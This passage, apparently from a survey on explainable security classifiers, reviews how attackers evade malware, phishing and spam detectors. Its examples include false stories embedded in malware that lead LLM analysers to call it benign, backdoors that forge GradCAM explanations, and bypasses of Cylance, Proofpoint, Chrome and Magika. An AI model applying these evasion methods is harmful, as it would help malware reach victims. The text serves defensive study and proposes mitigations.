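Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, compared direct instructions with a false story that presents malware as a legitimate security tool. They started with 50 malicious Windows programs, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 malicious before any changes. Adding direct instructions did not turn any of the 35 verdicts to benign. Adding the false story turned 30 of them. They also tested two newer models, and 40 malicious Linux programs:

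| Model | Windows: benign | Windows: anything below malicious | Linux: benign | Linux: anything below malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 88.6% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.9% | 0% | 7.5% |

The difference between instructions and a story makes sense because a model can ignore any commands in a file but has to use the file's contents as evidence, and the story is written to look like evidence. Choi and colleagues think the attack was weaker on Linux because the story fitted the Linux programs less well. Many of them resembled malware for hijacking internet-connected devices, which has less in common with security software.

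The downgrades for the two newer models are harder to interpret. For Windows, the researchers compared every file's new verdict with Gemini's original verdict, not with each model's own. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files suspicious both before and after the change, and any of those among the 35 would count as downgrades even though the story did not change their label. The effect on confidence was clearer. When GPT-5.5 Pro still called a file malicious, its stated confidence fell by an average of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.019 for Claude Opus 4.7. A product that sorts alerts by confidence could rank such files lower.

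Some of the altered files also got past Windows Defender, a conventional antivirus product. It had detected 39 of the 50 original Windows programs and missed 10 of those 39 after the change. Choi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the file's structure, since Defender doesn't interpret the story. They did not run the altered programs to confirm that they still worked, but they had left the executable code and imports untouched.

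The model's written reasons helped the attacker in this experiment, who didn't need SHAP, a surrogate or any knowledge of the model's internals. Models had identified an earlier version of the story as an attempt to excuse the file, so the researchers rewrote it. A product that shows its full reasoning could give a malware author the same feedback. The researchers did not measure how much longer the rewriting would have taken with verdicts alone.

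### False accounts of what the code does

A language model can interpret a program correctly and still describe it wrongly. Guzmán Lorenzo planted misleading names in two harmless programs, scrambled the code and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover a readable version. One program was a physics simulation in which the force that pushes points apart was named "attraction". The other finds paths through a grid. The recovered code contained wrong names in all eight standard runs on the simulation and all five on the pathfinding program.

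In 15 of 17 runs on the simulation, the same response also correctly described what the code did. The model could name a variable "attraction" and explain in a comment beside it that the force was repulsive. A person who read both might notice the contradiction, but a tool that searched only the recovered code would get the wrong name.

Telling the model to check each name against the mathematics didn't help. Wrong names survived in all 12 runs across four prompts, including one which warned that the names might be adversarial. Asking for a fresh implementation reduced that rate from 100% to 20% for the simulation and to zero for the other program. The study was small, and one person designed the tests and scored the descriptions. The programs weren't malware, and the model did correct names that suggested malicious activity.

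When Gemini 2.5 Pro called malware benign in the *ALIBI* tests, it used the attacker's story to explain the suspicious evidence, so both its verdict and its explanation were wrong. It is less clear how often a model labels malware correctly but explains it falsely, because Choi and colleagues measured verdicts and confidence, and Guzmán Lorenzo measured names in harmless code.

### Keeping the file's claims separate from the facts

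The usual advice is to treat everything in a file as data. Choi marked extracted text as untrusted and told the models not to follow instructions in it. With these precautions, adding instruction-like text made no detectable difference to the share of malware that raised an alert. Direct instructions also failed against Gemini, but a false story doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

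A broader warning partly protects against stories. Choi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that attackers control a file's text and that any claim in the file about itself needs verification. Benign verdicts fell from 29 of 35 to 15. All 35 files were malicious, so the test didn't measure how many harmless programs the warning would cause the model to flag.

They therefore recommend that a separate program check claims before they reach the model. It could verify the digital signature and compare the claimed publisher with the name on the certificate, then label each claim for the model as verified, unverified or contradicted. The toy detector already does this for signatures.

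Vendors can also look for the embedded text. Fetterman argues that it must be in plain text and is therefore always detectable. This argument is more convincing for commands addressed to a model than for a story that reads like ordinary product information. Alarming words aren't a reliable sign of malware either. In *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, veritas (2026) found functions named after work on poisons in a script for identifying web browsers.

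BugsToday recommends escalating any file that a model refuses to process and never counting a refusal as a clean verdict. Under this rule, an attacker could still trigger refusals to waste analysts' time, but could no longer use them to get malware approved.

To check a model's written account of a program, a vendor needs evidence that doesn't come from that model. SC Media quotes researchers at the security company Socket as saying that pattern-matching rules, string extraction and behavioural rules still work on malware with embedded text. ESET's Juraj Janosik similarly recommends using sandboxing, reputation systems and human expertise alongside AI (Markovic, 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*). A claim that a program never contacts the internet is wrong if a sandbox records a connection. If the sandbox records no connection, that is weaker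 evidence that the claim is right, because the program may behave differently under other conditions. Asking the model to review its own account is a weak check because, as Choi notes, both answers may share the same errors.

Choi also tested a way to make the reasons determine the verdict. The model lists claims about the file, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed formula adds up their scores. A severity-4 claim that the program arranges to restart itself adds 2.0 × 1.25 = 2.5, and a severity-3 claim that it comes from a trusted publisher subtracts 1.5. If a signature check contradicts the publisher claim, an analyst can delete it and recalculate the verdict without running the model again.

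The model still chooses the claims, so they can include a false story, and Choi did not have experts check whether they were true. The method was also less accurate than asking for a verdict directly, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points across all six models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. A vendor could use the direct verdict and collect the claims separately for analysts to review, but the claims would then no longer be the reasons for the verdict.

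## Using explanations to detect attacks

An attack that changes a detector's verdict may also produce an odd explanation for it. If an app's benign verdict rests mostly on ten obscure web addresses, an analyst or a program that checks explanations might notice. Researchers have used explanations to flag altered inputs, find backdoor triggers and poisoned samples, and work out why an evasion succeeded. The vendor can run such checks internally, without showing customers the explanations.

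Removing the packing and the socket and adding version information makes the toy file's verdict benign, but the explanation is odd because the largest attribution, 1.25 for the missing signature, still points towards malicious. However, a harmless hobby program with the same five features would get the same explanation. A check on explanations can only pick up patterns that the detector missed in those features.

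### Flagging altered inputs

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a second network to recognise adversarial images from SHAP values. They applied SHAP to the units in the classifier's last hidden layer rather than to the pixels, because those units represent high-level features. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 64 units and ten classes give each image 640 SHAP values, which they call its signature.

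They expected an attack to change an image's fragile features but not its sturdier ones, producing a mixed signature. In one example, they altered a picture of a car so that the classifier labeled it a cat. The altered picture's signature kept two of the five bands typical of cars and gained part of a cluster typical of cats.

The second network learned from about 19,000 normal and 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images. It rated a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one with a probability of 0.966, or 0.967 for handwritten digits. The results were about the same (0.965 and 0.973) when Fidel and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training data and tested on that type. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of normal images, the network caught a high share of adversarial images for most types of attack.

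It isn't clear how much SHAP contributed. The step from the last hidden layer to the class scores is linear apart from a final rescaling, so each SHAP value is roughly a weight times the difference between a unit's value and its average. A second network could probably learn much the same pattern directly from the units' values, but Fidel and colleagues did not test this.

Mixed signatures may also be weaker evidence of an attack in security. A car rarely has features of a cat, but many harmless installers are packed and some spyware has a valid digital signature. In 2021, Tcydenova and colleagues applied a similar idea to intrusion detection, using profiles of LIME explanations.

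### How many alarms a check would raise

The detector labels successful evasions benign, so the vendor has to run the check on files that the detector has passed. Suppose the vendor checks a million benign files a day and the check has a false alarm rate of 1%. The check will raise 10,000 false alarms a day. If 100 altered malicious files arrive the same day and the check catches them all, only about 1% of the alarms will be real.

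For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.01%, which is 500 times lower than the 5% setting in the image experiment. Analysts could not review 10,000 extra files a day, but a vendor might be able to run them in a sandbox. A check with many false alarms could therefore still help choose which files to examine automatically.

### How attributions shift under attack

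Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how far attacks move the explanations of security classifiers. They used one dataset of phishing addresses and three of network traffic. For each feature, they took the average distance between its SHAP value on the altered input and on the original:

$$\Delta_i(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\phi_i(x_{\text{adv}}) - \phi_i(x)\bigr|$$

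Here ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any feature, up to 0.3 standard deviations. They then averaged this drift over all features to get $\bar D(\varepsilon)$, and summarised it in an Explainability Stability Index:

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

If drift grew in proportion to the size of the change, the index would be 0.5. A value near zero means that even very small changes move the attributions almost as far as the largest ones do. They calculated it for two kinds of tree model under two attacks. ZOO estimates gradients by making small changes to the input, while Square Attack searches at random and keeps whatever changes help:

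| Dataset | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, Square | XGBoost, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

Attributions clearly move under attack. Rajhans and Khawarey tested ten values of ε, including zero. With those values, the index can't fall below about 0.056 unless attributions drift less as the input changes more. XGBoost reached this minimum on HIKARI-2021, so the smallest change they tried moved its attributions about as far as the largest.

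But the pattern is too irregular to base an alarm on. Under ZOO, the random forest had the higher index on every dataset, but under Square Attack it tied with the other model on one dataset and had the lower index on another. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this reversal to how the index scales each model's drift by that model's own maximum. When they repeated the comparison with five random seeds, the random forest had the higher index in all five on UNSW-NB15 but in only three on NF-ToN-IoT.

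A more basic problem is that drift measures the distance from the original input's explanation, and a vendor that receives an altered file normally doesn't have the original. The vendor may have something close, such as an earlier version of the same malware, but then it has to separate the effects of the attack from those of ordinary updates.

ZOO's results suggest this would be difficult. On the phishing data, ZOO hardly ever changed XGBoost's classification, because the model's score changes in steps and ZOO's tiny test changes usually fall within one step. Its alterations were effectively random noise, yet they moved the attributions substantially, so small harmless variations might do the same. Rajhans and Khawarey did not build an alarm or measure false alarms, so the study is good evidence that explanations are unstable, but not that a vendor could use that instability to detect attacks.

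### Finding triggers in images

Backdoor triggers should be easier to find, because a small trigger has to outweigh everything else in the input. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses this outsized influence to detect both triggers and adversarial patches, which are printed or digital stickers that make an ordinary classifier output the attacker's chosen class.

SentiNet runs GradCAM on an image and cuts out the most influential region, leaving out parts that also support other likely classes. It pastes the region onto about 100 clean images and counts how many predictions change to the class predicted for the original image. A region might also change the prediction just by covering the object, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's contents and measures the classifier's confidence. A trigger changes many predictions, while noise of the same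 shape leaves the classifier confident. SentiNet learns the normal range of both measurements from clean images and flags any image outside it, so the defender needs no examples of attacks.

| Attack | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger added by altering a face recognition network | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Trigger added by poisoning a road sign detector | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Digital patch, unaltered network | 98.5% | 4.8% |
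| Printed patch on video, unaltered network | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Chou and colleagues think the road sign results were worse because that network produces coarser heat maps. The lowest false alarm rate comes from one mistake in 400 clean images, and 400 images are far too few to establish a rate of 0.01%.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the suspicious region instead of raising an alarm. It also uses GradCAM to find the region, then covers it and fills in what was probably there with a generative network. Leaving the region blank lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. On four image datasets, the method reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 100% to nearly zero.

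Because Februus alters every input, its drawback is mistakes on clean images rather than false alarms. Doan and colleagues report no loss of performance, but when Noppel ran Februus on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 92.5% to 85.6%.

### Why malware features are harder

Malware feature vectors have no spatial layout, so they have no obvious region to cut out. A defender could instead take the features that contributed most to a file's benign verdict, copy them into known malware and count how many verdicts change.

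This test would give the wrong result on the toy detector. Of the 32 possible programs, the detector classifies 11 unsigned ones as malicious, and adding a valid signature changes 9 of those classifications to benign. By SentiNet's reasoning, the signature looks like a trigger, although it is the detector's best legitimate evidence that a program is harmless. A single feature can legitimately have a large effect on how a program is classified, whereas a small patch shouldn't determine how a photograph is classified. Copying features between vectors can also produce combinations that no real program has.

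Defenders can also look for poison in the training data. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a method for images that explains every training sample, clusters the explanations and combines those in each cluster to reveal regions the model has wrongly learned to rely on. They leave open whether poisoned samples could evade this method by fooling the explainer. The closest tests on malware are those of the filters that look for poison among the most important features. The best of these filters also removed many clean files.

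### Working out why an evasion succeeded

An evasion rate measures how often an attack worked but doesn't show which changes were responsible. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) explain the classifier's verdict on each altered sample and check whether every changed feature now pushes that verdict in the attacker's direction.

Suppose an attacker starts with an unsigned malware program whose only suspicious feature in the toy detector is packing, which gives it a score of 0.6. The attacker adds a signature, and the altered program also opens a socket. The score falls to −0.9, so the evasion works. But the signature's attribution is −1.25 and the socket's is 0.5, so one of the two changes worked against the attacker.

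Amich and Eshete used EMBER, handwritten digits and their own sandbox recordings of 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. On average across eight models, 36% of the changes worked against the attacker. In 45% of the altered samples, at most half of the changes helped the attacker.

They then used the explanations to improve the attack, by changing only features that pushed towards the correct verdict. These are the results for five of the malware detectors, using LIME:

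| Detector | Changes against the attacker, ordinary attack | Same, guided attack | Accuracy under ordinary attack | Accuracy under guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox data, logistic regression | 38.9% | 6.0% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Sandbox data, decision tree | 37.9% | 3.4% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Sandbox data, random forest | 60.7% | 51.3% | 18.6% | 0% |
| EMBER, LightGBM | 7.5% | 2.7% | 56.1% | 27.2% |
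| EMBER, neural network | 4.9% | 2.7% | 12.1% | 11.7% |

Amich and Eshete read the 60.7% as a sign that the random forest resists changes to single features, but it seems more likely that LIME explains this random forest badly. The guided attack changed only features that LIME had marked as worth changing, and the random forest then missed all of the malware. Yet in LIME's explanations after the attack, 51.3% of the changes appeared to have worked against the attacker. Amich and Eshete acknowledge that LIME's linear approximation may be inaccurate for such models.

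This kind of diagnosis has no detection rate or false alarm rate, because the defender must already know that a sample is adversarial and which features changed. It suits a vendor that attacks its own detector before release and wants to know which features to strengthen. An attacker with a copy of the detector can use the same analysis to decide what to change next.

### Attackers who know about the check

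An attacker who expects any check that relies on explanations can try to forge the explanation too. Fidel and colleagues left such attackers to future work, noting that SHAP is hard to attack with gradients because its calculation is not differentiable. That is probably weak protection, since attackers can often substitute a differentiable approximation.

Noppel tested the objection directly on SentiNet and Februus. He altered CIFAR-10 classifiers so that a trigger changed the verdict while GradCAM kept showing what it would have shown without the trigger. The attacker in this test controls the training of the model. With GradCAM's highlighted region set at 15% of the maximum relevance for SentiNet, the results were:

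| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor that also forges the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the trigger and SentiNet's region | 71% | 0–1% |
| Accuracy in separating triggered from clean images | 99% | 61–65% |
| Attack success before Februus | 100% | 99.9% |
| Attack success after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9–100% |

Guessing would give 50% in the second row. The test also favoured the defender, because Noppel used labelled examples of both clean and triggered images to train the classifier that separated them, while SentiNet normally learns only from clean images. Both defences failed because GradCAM no longer pointed to the trigger, so SentiNet tested a harmless part of the image and Februus painted over one.

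To rule out this attack, a defender would want a guarantee that the explanation changes noticeably whenever the verdict flips. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that such a guarantee would help an attacker who wants to change the verdict and replace the true explanation with any other.

### Whether fooling both costs the attacker more

Defenders can reply that a check is worthwhile if it makes attacks harder, even if it can't stop them all. The best support for this comes from Chou and colleagues, who attacked SentiNet with full knowledge of how it works. They designed patches to both fool an unaltered classifier and keep GradCAM from highlighting most of the patch. The two goals conflicted, and at the best balance between them only about 10% of attempts achieved both.

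That figure depends on confining the attacker to a small patch. When Chou and colleagues allowed changes across the whole image, they could reproduce a chosen heat map almost exactly. Partly transparent patches that covered more than 35% of the image could also stay below SentiNet's threshold while fooling the classifier 90% of the time.

The extra difficulty of forging the explanation almost disappears once the attacker has altered the model. In another of Noppel's experiments, a backdoor forged the explanation while ordinary adversarial changes to the image controlled the verdict. These changes succeeded 70.3% of the time without the trigger and 65.7% with it. Designing the changes around the trigger raised the rate to 68.3%, only about two percentage points below the rate without the trigger.

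A defender could make these attacks harder by running several explainers or choosing one at random, since a model altered to fool one explainer usually doesn't fool another. Noppel fooled three at once, but the attacker has to know which explainers to prepare for, and Noppel thinks preparing for every possible one is probably impractical.

Adding random noise to the input was a poor defence. The classifier's accuracy on clean images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, while the backdoor kept working until about 2.5. Averaging the explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input weakened the forgery slightly, until Noppel included the averaging in the attack.

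For malware, Noppel tested only an attacker who controls training. An attacker who can alter only the malware would probably find it harder to fool both the detector and a check on its explanations, because only some features can change without breaking the program. None of these studies measured how much harder this would be.

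## What security products have exposed and how attackers used it

Most of the attackers in earlier sections computed explanations on a model they held. Commercial products reveal less to outsiders, but they do return scores and verdicts, write logs, and sometimes install a model on the customer's machine. In the attacks below, researchers evaded the detectors using scores, a detailed log, a list of features or the model itself, and none of the attacks relied on published SHAP values.

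### Who sees what

Spam filters often write their findings into an email's header, a block of technical lines that mail programs usually hide. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, can list every rule that a message matched and the points each rule added. Because the filter adds up these points to score the message, the list is a complete feature attribution. Anyone who receives the message can read the list, including an attacker who sends test messages to their own account.

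Public scanning sites such as VirusTotal let anyone upload a file and see which antivirus engines flag it, usually with a name for the malware but no list of features. Consoles for security analysts tend to show more, such as the behaviour that triggered an alert, but only to customers. Some products run a classifier, or the part that computes its features, on the user's device, where anyone with a debugger can study it.

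Researchers have used such information against at least five products:

| Product | Year | What outsiders could read | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's phishing filter | 2016 | The model, with the names of its features disguised | University researchers |
| CylancePROTECT antivirus | 2019 | A detailed log of how the product scored files | A security company |
| Proofpoint's email filter | 2019 | Scores in email headers | A security company |
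| Kaspersky's antimalware product | 2021 | The software that computes the features | Kaspersky's own researchers |
| Gmail's file-type classifier | 2025 | The model | Researchers, most of them at Google |

### A phishing filter inside the browser

Chrome's phishing filter scored each page that wasn't already on a blacklist. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues ran Chrome's open-source version in a debugger and found that the filter was a logistic regression:

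$$L = W_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{2130} W_i \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} V_{i,j}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e^L}{1+e^L}$$

Each $W_i$ after the first is the weight of a rule, and each $V_{i,j}$ is the value, from 0 to 1, of one of that rule's features. Each rule has one to four features. The arithmetic is much like the toy detector's, except that a rule with several features has no effect if any of them is absent. If a page scored 0.5 or more, Chrome checked it with Google's servers. Chrome treated any other page as legitimate without this check.

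The weights were unprotected in memory, but Google had hashed the names of the 1,009 features. Hashing turns text into a code that is impractical to reverse, although anyone can hash a guess and compare the codes. The features were mostly words, short phrases and parts of web addresses, so they were easy to guess. After about a day of computing, Liang and colleagues had identified 815 features and could read 1,807 of the 2,130 rules in full.

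They then took 100 recent phishing pages and either added features that lowered the score or removed features that raised it. Both methods got all 100 pages past the filter. In one case, adding six phrases to a fake bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. $L$ fell from about 6.6 to −1.0, or roughly 1.25 per phrase. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate this drop before changing the page, and needs no explainer because the weights of such a simple model already explain its scores.

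Liang and colleagues considered longer phrases, closed source code and deliberately confusing code as defences, but expected attackers to get around them all. They called protecting classifiers on users' devices an open problem. Google later added a neural network that judges pages by their appearance. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) report in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that they could bypass this network completely with phishing pages that remained visually effective.

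### A log that revealed a second model

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber turned on detailed logging in CylancePROTECT, which used a neural network to classify programs. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the log exposed how the product scored a file's reputation and combined its models. The researchers used the log to work out which attributes raised or lowered the reputation score, and by how much. Of the five cases, this comes closest to an exposed feature attribution, though the researchers had to derive the attributions themselves.

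They also found that a second model could overrule the main one if it classified a file as good. It was as if the toy detector had a sixth feature with a weight of −100, which would let an attacker ignore the other five. To get malware approved, the researchers only had to append text strings from a video game to it.

Estimates of the bypass's success rate vary. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers report that it worked for all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the rate at about 85%, but adds that it was only 50% in Cylance's own tests. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it worked only "in certain circumstances".

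Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019. By 21 July, the vendor had fixed its cloud-based scoring and promised new software for customers' machines within days. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight. None of these changes concerned the log. The CERT Coordination Center expected the changes to stop the published strings from working, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly allow similar attacks. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported in an update to *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

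### Scores in email headers

Proofpoint's email filter wrote scores into the header of each message. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. They trained a neural network to predict one of these scores from the words in the email. That score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages.

A sender can't normally see the header containing the scores that a filter adds on the recipient's side. But Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if the recipient's address did not exist, a mail server behind the filter could return the message to the sender with the scores still attached.

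The researchers used the exposed scores to build a copy of the model. The scores did not name any features, so the researchers computed their own explanations by searching the copy for influential words. They then wrote malicious emails that got good scores from the real filter. Of the five cases, this one most resembles the laboratory attacks in earlier sections.

NIST added the flaw to the US vulnerability database on 30 March 2020 (*CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, 2020). Proofpoint rated it low severity, 3.7 out of 10. It said the copied score was an interim value the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it did not detect malware. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated in real time and separately for each recipient. These are good reasons to think a copy would have been less useful against many customers. However, MITRE records, without giving a success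 rate, that the researchers got emails past the live system.

Proofpoint recommended that customers set the filter to check that a recipient existed, which would stop servers from returning messages with the scores attached. Customers could also stop adding the scores to headers. Proofpoint said customers mostly used the scores to see results in other systems, and that removing them would not make the filter less effective.

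### Attacking the parts around a detector

Kaspersky's product computed features on the user's machine and sent them to a classifier in the cloud. In 2021, the company's researchers reverse-engineered the local software to learn which features the classifier used. They labeled files by scanning them with the product, trained a surrogate model on those labels, and altered malware to evade the surrogate. Most of the altered files also evaded the real classifier. The researchers needed only verdicts and the list of features, so they would have learned little more from an alert that named a few features.

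One of the models Gmail uses, Magika, is public in full. Gmail checks attachments for known signatures, then uses several classifiers, including Magika, to identify the file type and choose a specialised malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that the public version of Magika had exactly the same parameters as Gmail's.

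Because a copy of Magika was public, the researchers could use its gradients. Changing just 13 bytes of a malware sample fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Google's permission, they also sent malware through Gmail's full system. This was harder because they had to change or remove the file extension and fool other classifiers that used fixed rules. Some recipients might hesitate to open a file without a familiar extension.

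Google has since deployed a version that scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Against this version, even an attacker with a lot of computing power had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues point out that the number of bytes is an imperfect measure of effort, since malware authors can often change far more than 50.

In three of the five cases, attackers could succeed without fooling the strongest detector. Chrome sent Google's servers only the pages that its own filter flagged as suspicious, Cylance's second model could override the main one, and Magika's output helped determine which scanner examined a file. A vendor deciding what to reveal therefore has to consider every model that can override the main detector or keep pages or files from reaching it.

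### What criminals have done

MITRE classifies the Cylance and Proofpoint cases under the technique "Discover AI Model Outputs", which it defines as finding outputs, such as class scores, that the system doesn't need to reveal and that aren't meant for the end user. These outputs may be in logs or in replies to other programs. Read literally, the definition excludes explanations that a vendor shows to users on purpose.

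In its July 2026 edition, MITRE rates the technique "Demonstrated", which is lower than "Realized", the rating for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. It also lists both cases as exercises rather than incidents.

None of the cases here involved a criminal who used a feature attribution exposed by a product. MITRE's rating implies that MITRE also knew of no real attack that exploited exposed scores. But such an attack would be hard to recognise, because a vendor that finds evasive malware usually can't tell whether its author read an alert, ran SHAP on a surrogate or kept making changes until one worked.

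The real incidents that MITRE records involved simpler methods. In 2020, McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a public tool to generate variants of a single sample and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Most of the variants did not run, but several vendors began to classify them as that ransomware. The uploader poisoned the data without needing to know which features any detector used.

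Two people in China fooled a tax office's face recognition system in a fraud that began in 2018 and brought in $77 million. They bought photographs on a black market, animated them with software and presented the video through modified phones. This method did not require knowledge of the model's internals.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that real attackers generally use simple tactics. The cropped and blurred phishing images in NIST's taxonomy come from their work. They also analysed a 2021 contest on evading phishing detectors. The malware authors who addressed language models also used a simple tactic, since they only had to add text to a file.

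Simple changes to an input can greatly reduce detection. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks tested a detector for the domain names that infected computers generate to contact their controllers. It recognised more than 70% of the names from 16 malware families. Inserting a single string into each name reduced the share it recognised to under 25%.

For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says, citing Apruzzese and colleagues, that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients. It adds that vendors don't design intrusion detectors for outsiders to query. Nasr and colleagues say that attackers have very rarely used gradients to harm production systems. The usual explanation, they say, is that easier methods exist. They consider Gmail an exception, because fooling Magika took less work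 than disguising malware from a specialised scanner.

Criminals who don't use gradients probably don't often run SHAP on a surrogate either, since both require a model and some expertise. This evidence is less reassuring about exposed explanations, because reading the reasons in an alert and changing what they mention would also be a simple tactic.

### If AI agents do the probing

People planned and carried out the attacks on these five products, so the cases are not direct evidence about AI agents that probe detectors on their own. Agents could make explanations less useful to attackers by making trial and error easier. In the InSDN experiment, SHAP saved roughly ten guesses, which would hardly matter to an agent that could make hundreds of unattended attempts on a copy of the detector.

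Skylight Cyber's researchers had to read public talks and patents, study Cylance's log and work out how the two models interacted. An agent that could do this work would make a similar log useful to many more people, including attackers who lack the skill to interpret it themselves.

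## Limiting and hardening exposed explanations

A vendor that shows explanations to outsiders can limit what an attacker learns from them about the detector and make them harder to forge. These aims sometimes conflict. For example, showing the results of several explainers side by side makes forgery harder but gives an attacker more information about the detector. Limiting what a product shows does not affect an attacker who runs SHAP on a surrogate model.

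### Showing less of each explanation

The simplest limit is to print less. Suppose the toy detector has blocked the unsigned file that scores 3.1. An honest developer has a harmless installer with the same five features. The table compares what an attacker and the developer would learn from one reply:

| What the product shows | What the attacker learns | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
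| All five attributions | All five weights, if they know the averages | How far each change would lower the score |
| The top three reasons, in words | Direction and order of three effects | Enough to fix the installer by signing and unpacking it |
| The top reason, "no valid signature" | The name of one feature | To sign the installer, which leaves it at 0.6 and still blocked |
| The top category, "publisher information" | That the signature, the version information or both matter | The same, so they may add version information first and reach only 2.7 |

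The missing signature accounts for a third of the total attribution (1.25 of 3.7), so an explanation that names it alone leaves out most of the evidence against the file. Such an explanation is also less useful to an analyst, because many harmless programs lack a signature and the omitted write to the startup folder, which ranks third, would show where to look on an infected machine.

An attacker can learn more by varying the file. If they sign it, the top reason becomes "packed". Suppose the product also explains benign verdicts by naming the feature that pushed hardest towards malicious. If the attacker then removes the packing, the startup write and the socket one at a time, the top reason becomes the startup write, then the socket, then the missing version information. Five submissions reveal the order of all five weights, but not their sizes.

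The attacker learns much less if the product gives reasons only for malicious verdicts. The detector flags 13 of the 32 possible programs. The top reason is the missing signature for the 11 unsigned ones and packing for the two signed ones, so the explanations reveal only those two features, however many programs the attacker submits. The attacker could still work out the rest of the order from the verdicts, but would need more submissions. This restriction has little effect on analysts' daily work, since they mostly look at alerts, but it would hinder anyone investigating why the detector missed a piece of malware.

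Exact feature values can reveal more to an attacker than feature names alone. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion detector whose explanations include these values. The detector gave a minimum time-to-live of 31 as one reason for calling one flow benign, and a value of 254 as one reason for calling another malicious. Most benign flows in the dataset had the value 31, so anyone who read both explanations would know to aim for it. A product that showed only "packet header" would hide this value, but it would also prevent customers from noticing that the detector might have learned a quirk of one network.

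Counterfactuals are harder to trim, because they are useful only if they include the whole change. A vendor can withhold them and let developers appeal to its staff, who can check who is asking. Attackers then lose a ready-made list of changes, but developers have to wait for a person to tell them to sign and unpack the installer. Pachl and colleagues describe a milder measure from Goethals and colleagues, who showed that details in a counterfactual can identify a real person and proposed *k*-anonymous counterfactuals, which are vague enough to fit at least *k* people. These protect the people in the data but are not meant to hide the decision boundary.

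### Rounding, noise and delay

Rounded scores are almost as useful to an analyst as exact ones, but rounding may not protect the model much. Suppose the toy detector rounds its scores to whole numbers. The attacker submits the original file and the five versions that each differ in one feature, and gets scores of 3, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 3. The differences give weights of 2 for packing, 1 for the socket, 1 for the startup write, −2 for the signature and 0 for version information, with a constant of −1. Three of the weights and the constant are wrong, but this copy still gives the same verdict as the original on 31 of the 32 programs. The exception is an unsigned program that only writes to the startup folder.

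Random noise can mislead an honest reader more than an attacker. If the product adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each attribution, an analyst who reads one explanation of the toy file has a 43% chance of seeing packing wrongly ranked above the missing signature. An attacker who requests the explanation 100 times and averages the replies reduces that chance to about 4%. The vendor could return the same noise for identical features, but a linear detector's weights apply to every file, so the attacker could average over different files instead.

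Some evidence suggests that removing the numbers works better. In Magara and colleagues' extraction experiments, SHAP's ranking of features was no more useful to the attacker than a random choice, so an ordered list of feature names may be fairly safe against that attack. The closest result on noise comes from Milli and colleagues, who found that noisy averaging hardly hindered extraction, but that noise was not meant as a defence. Neither group measured how many more queries an attacker needs once a product rounds its attributions or adds noise to them.

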